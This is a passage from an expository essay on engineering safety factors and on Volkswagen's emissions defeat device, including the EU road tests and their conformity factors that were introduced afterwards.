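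The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson defended safety factors in *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) on the grounds that engineers can calculate probabilities only for failures they have thought of and can quantify. Extra strength also gives some protection against unknown failure mechanisms, mistakes in the theory and unforeseen uses. Even a calculated probability can be far off if its inputs are wrong. In the example above, if the engineers believe the standard deviations are 10 and they are really 20, they will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of almost 200. A safety factor resembles a crude uncertainty set, which engineers can choose without claiming to know how likely each load is.

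One objection is that such a factor is arbitrary, because if it covers what nobody can quantify, no calculation can determine whether it should be 1.4, 1.5 or 3. The history of the 1.4 factor supports this objection. According to Modlin and Zipay, engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20, a military spaceplane, and meant it to be used with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1.

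Decades of safe flying are good evidence that a factor of 1.5 is enough for conventional airliners, though a smaller one might also have been enough. They are much weaker evidence that 1.5 is enough for a new material or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. Raju and colleagues similarly argue that a project can't justify a factor below 1.4 by saying its loads are "well known", because that knowledge already justified the reduction from 1.5 to 1.4.

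Engineers can also combine the two approaches, using probabilities for the variation they have measured and adding a safety factor for the rest. But extra strength helps only against errors that act like a higher load or a weaker material, so it can't correct an audit that tests the product under the wrong conditions.

### Volkswagen and the road tests

Regulators in Europe and the United States used to check a car's nitrogen oxide emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped its diesel cars with software that recognized the test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.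 Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier by driving cars with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20.

A larger margin in the laboratory would not have helped. If regulators had halved the limit, Volkswagen could have made the emission controls work harder during the test and left them unchanged on the road. More laboratory tests would have given the same low figure, because the problem was proxy error that Volkswagen had created deliberately. It could do so because a computer-controlled engine can run differently whenever it detects a test, whereas a wing can't be built to stiffen only in a test rig.

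The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal, and from September 2017 new models had to pass one as well as the laboratory test. The car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, in town, on country roads and on motorways. The route and traffic vary, so software can't detect the test just by matching a fixed sequence of speeds.

The limit on the road is the laboratory limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*. For diesel cars, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre.

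| Start date for new models | Conformity factor | Limit on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

Conformity factors work like the anti-doping agency's guard band and give the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt. The European Commission justified setting the factor above 1 by the lower accuracy of portable instruments, and the initial factor of 2.1 also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid objected that the Commission was raising the legal limit. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018 that the Commission had no power to do so, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

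Even with a factor of 2.1, the road test was a better check on road emissions than the laboratory test. It would fail a car that emitted ten times the limit in traffic, while the nominally stricter laboratory test had passed such cars for years.

Road tests, too, are valid only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can tune a car to be clean inside those ranges. Volkswagen had already done something similar when it updated the software in its older diesels after the scandal. The new version kept the emission controls fully active only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. In July 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that this software was also a prohibited defeat device unless it met a narrow exception for protecting the engine, and that the exception could not apply if the controls would be cut back for most of the year under normal driving conditions.
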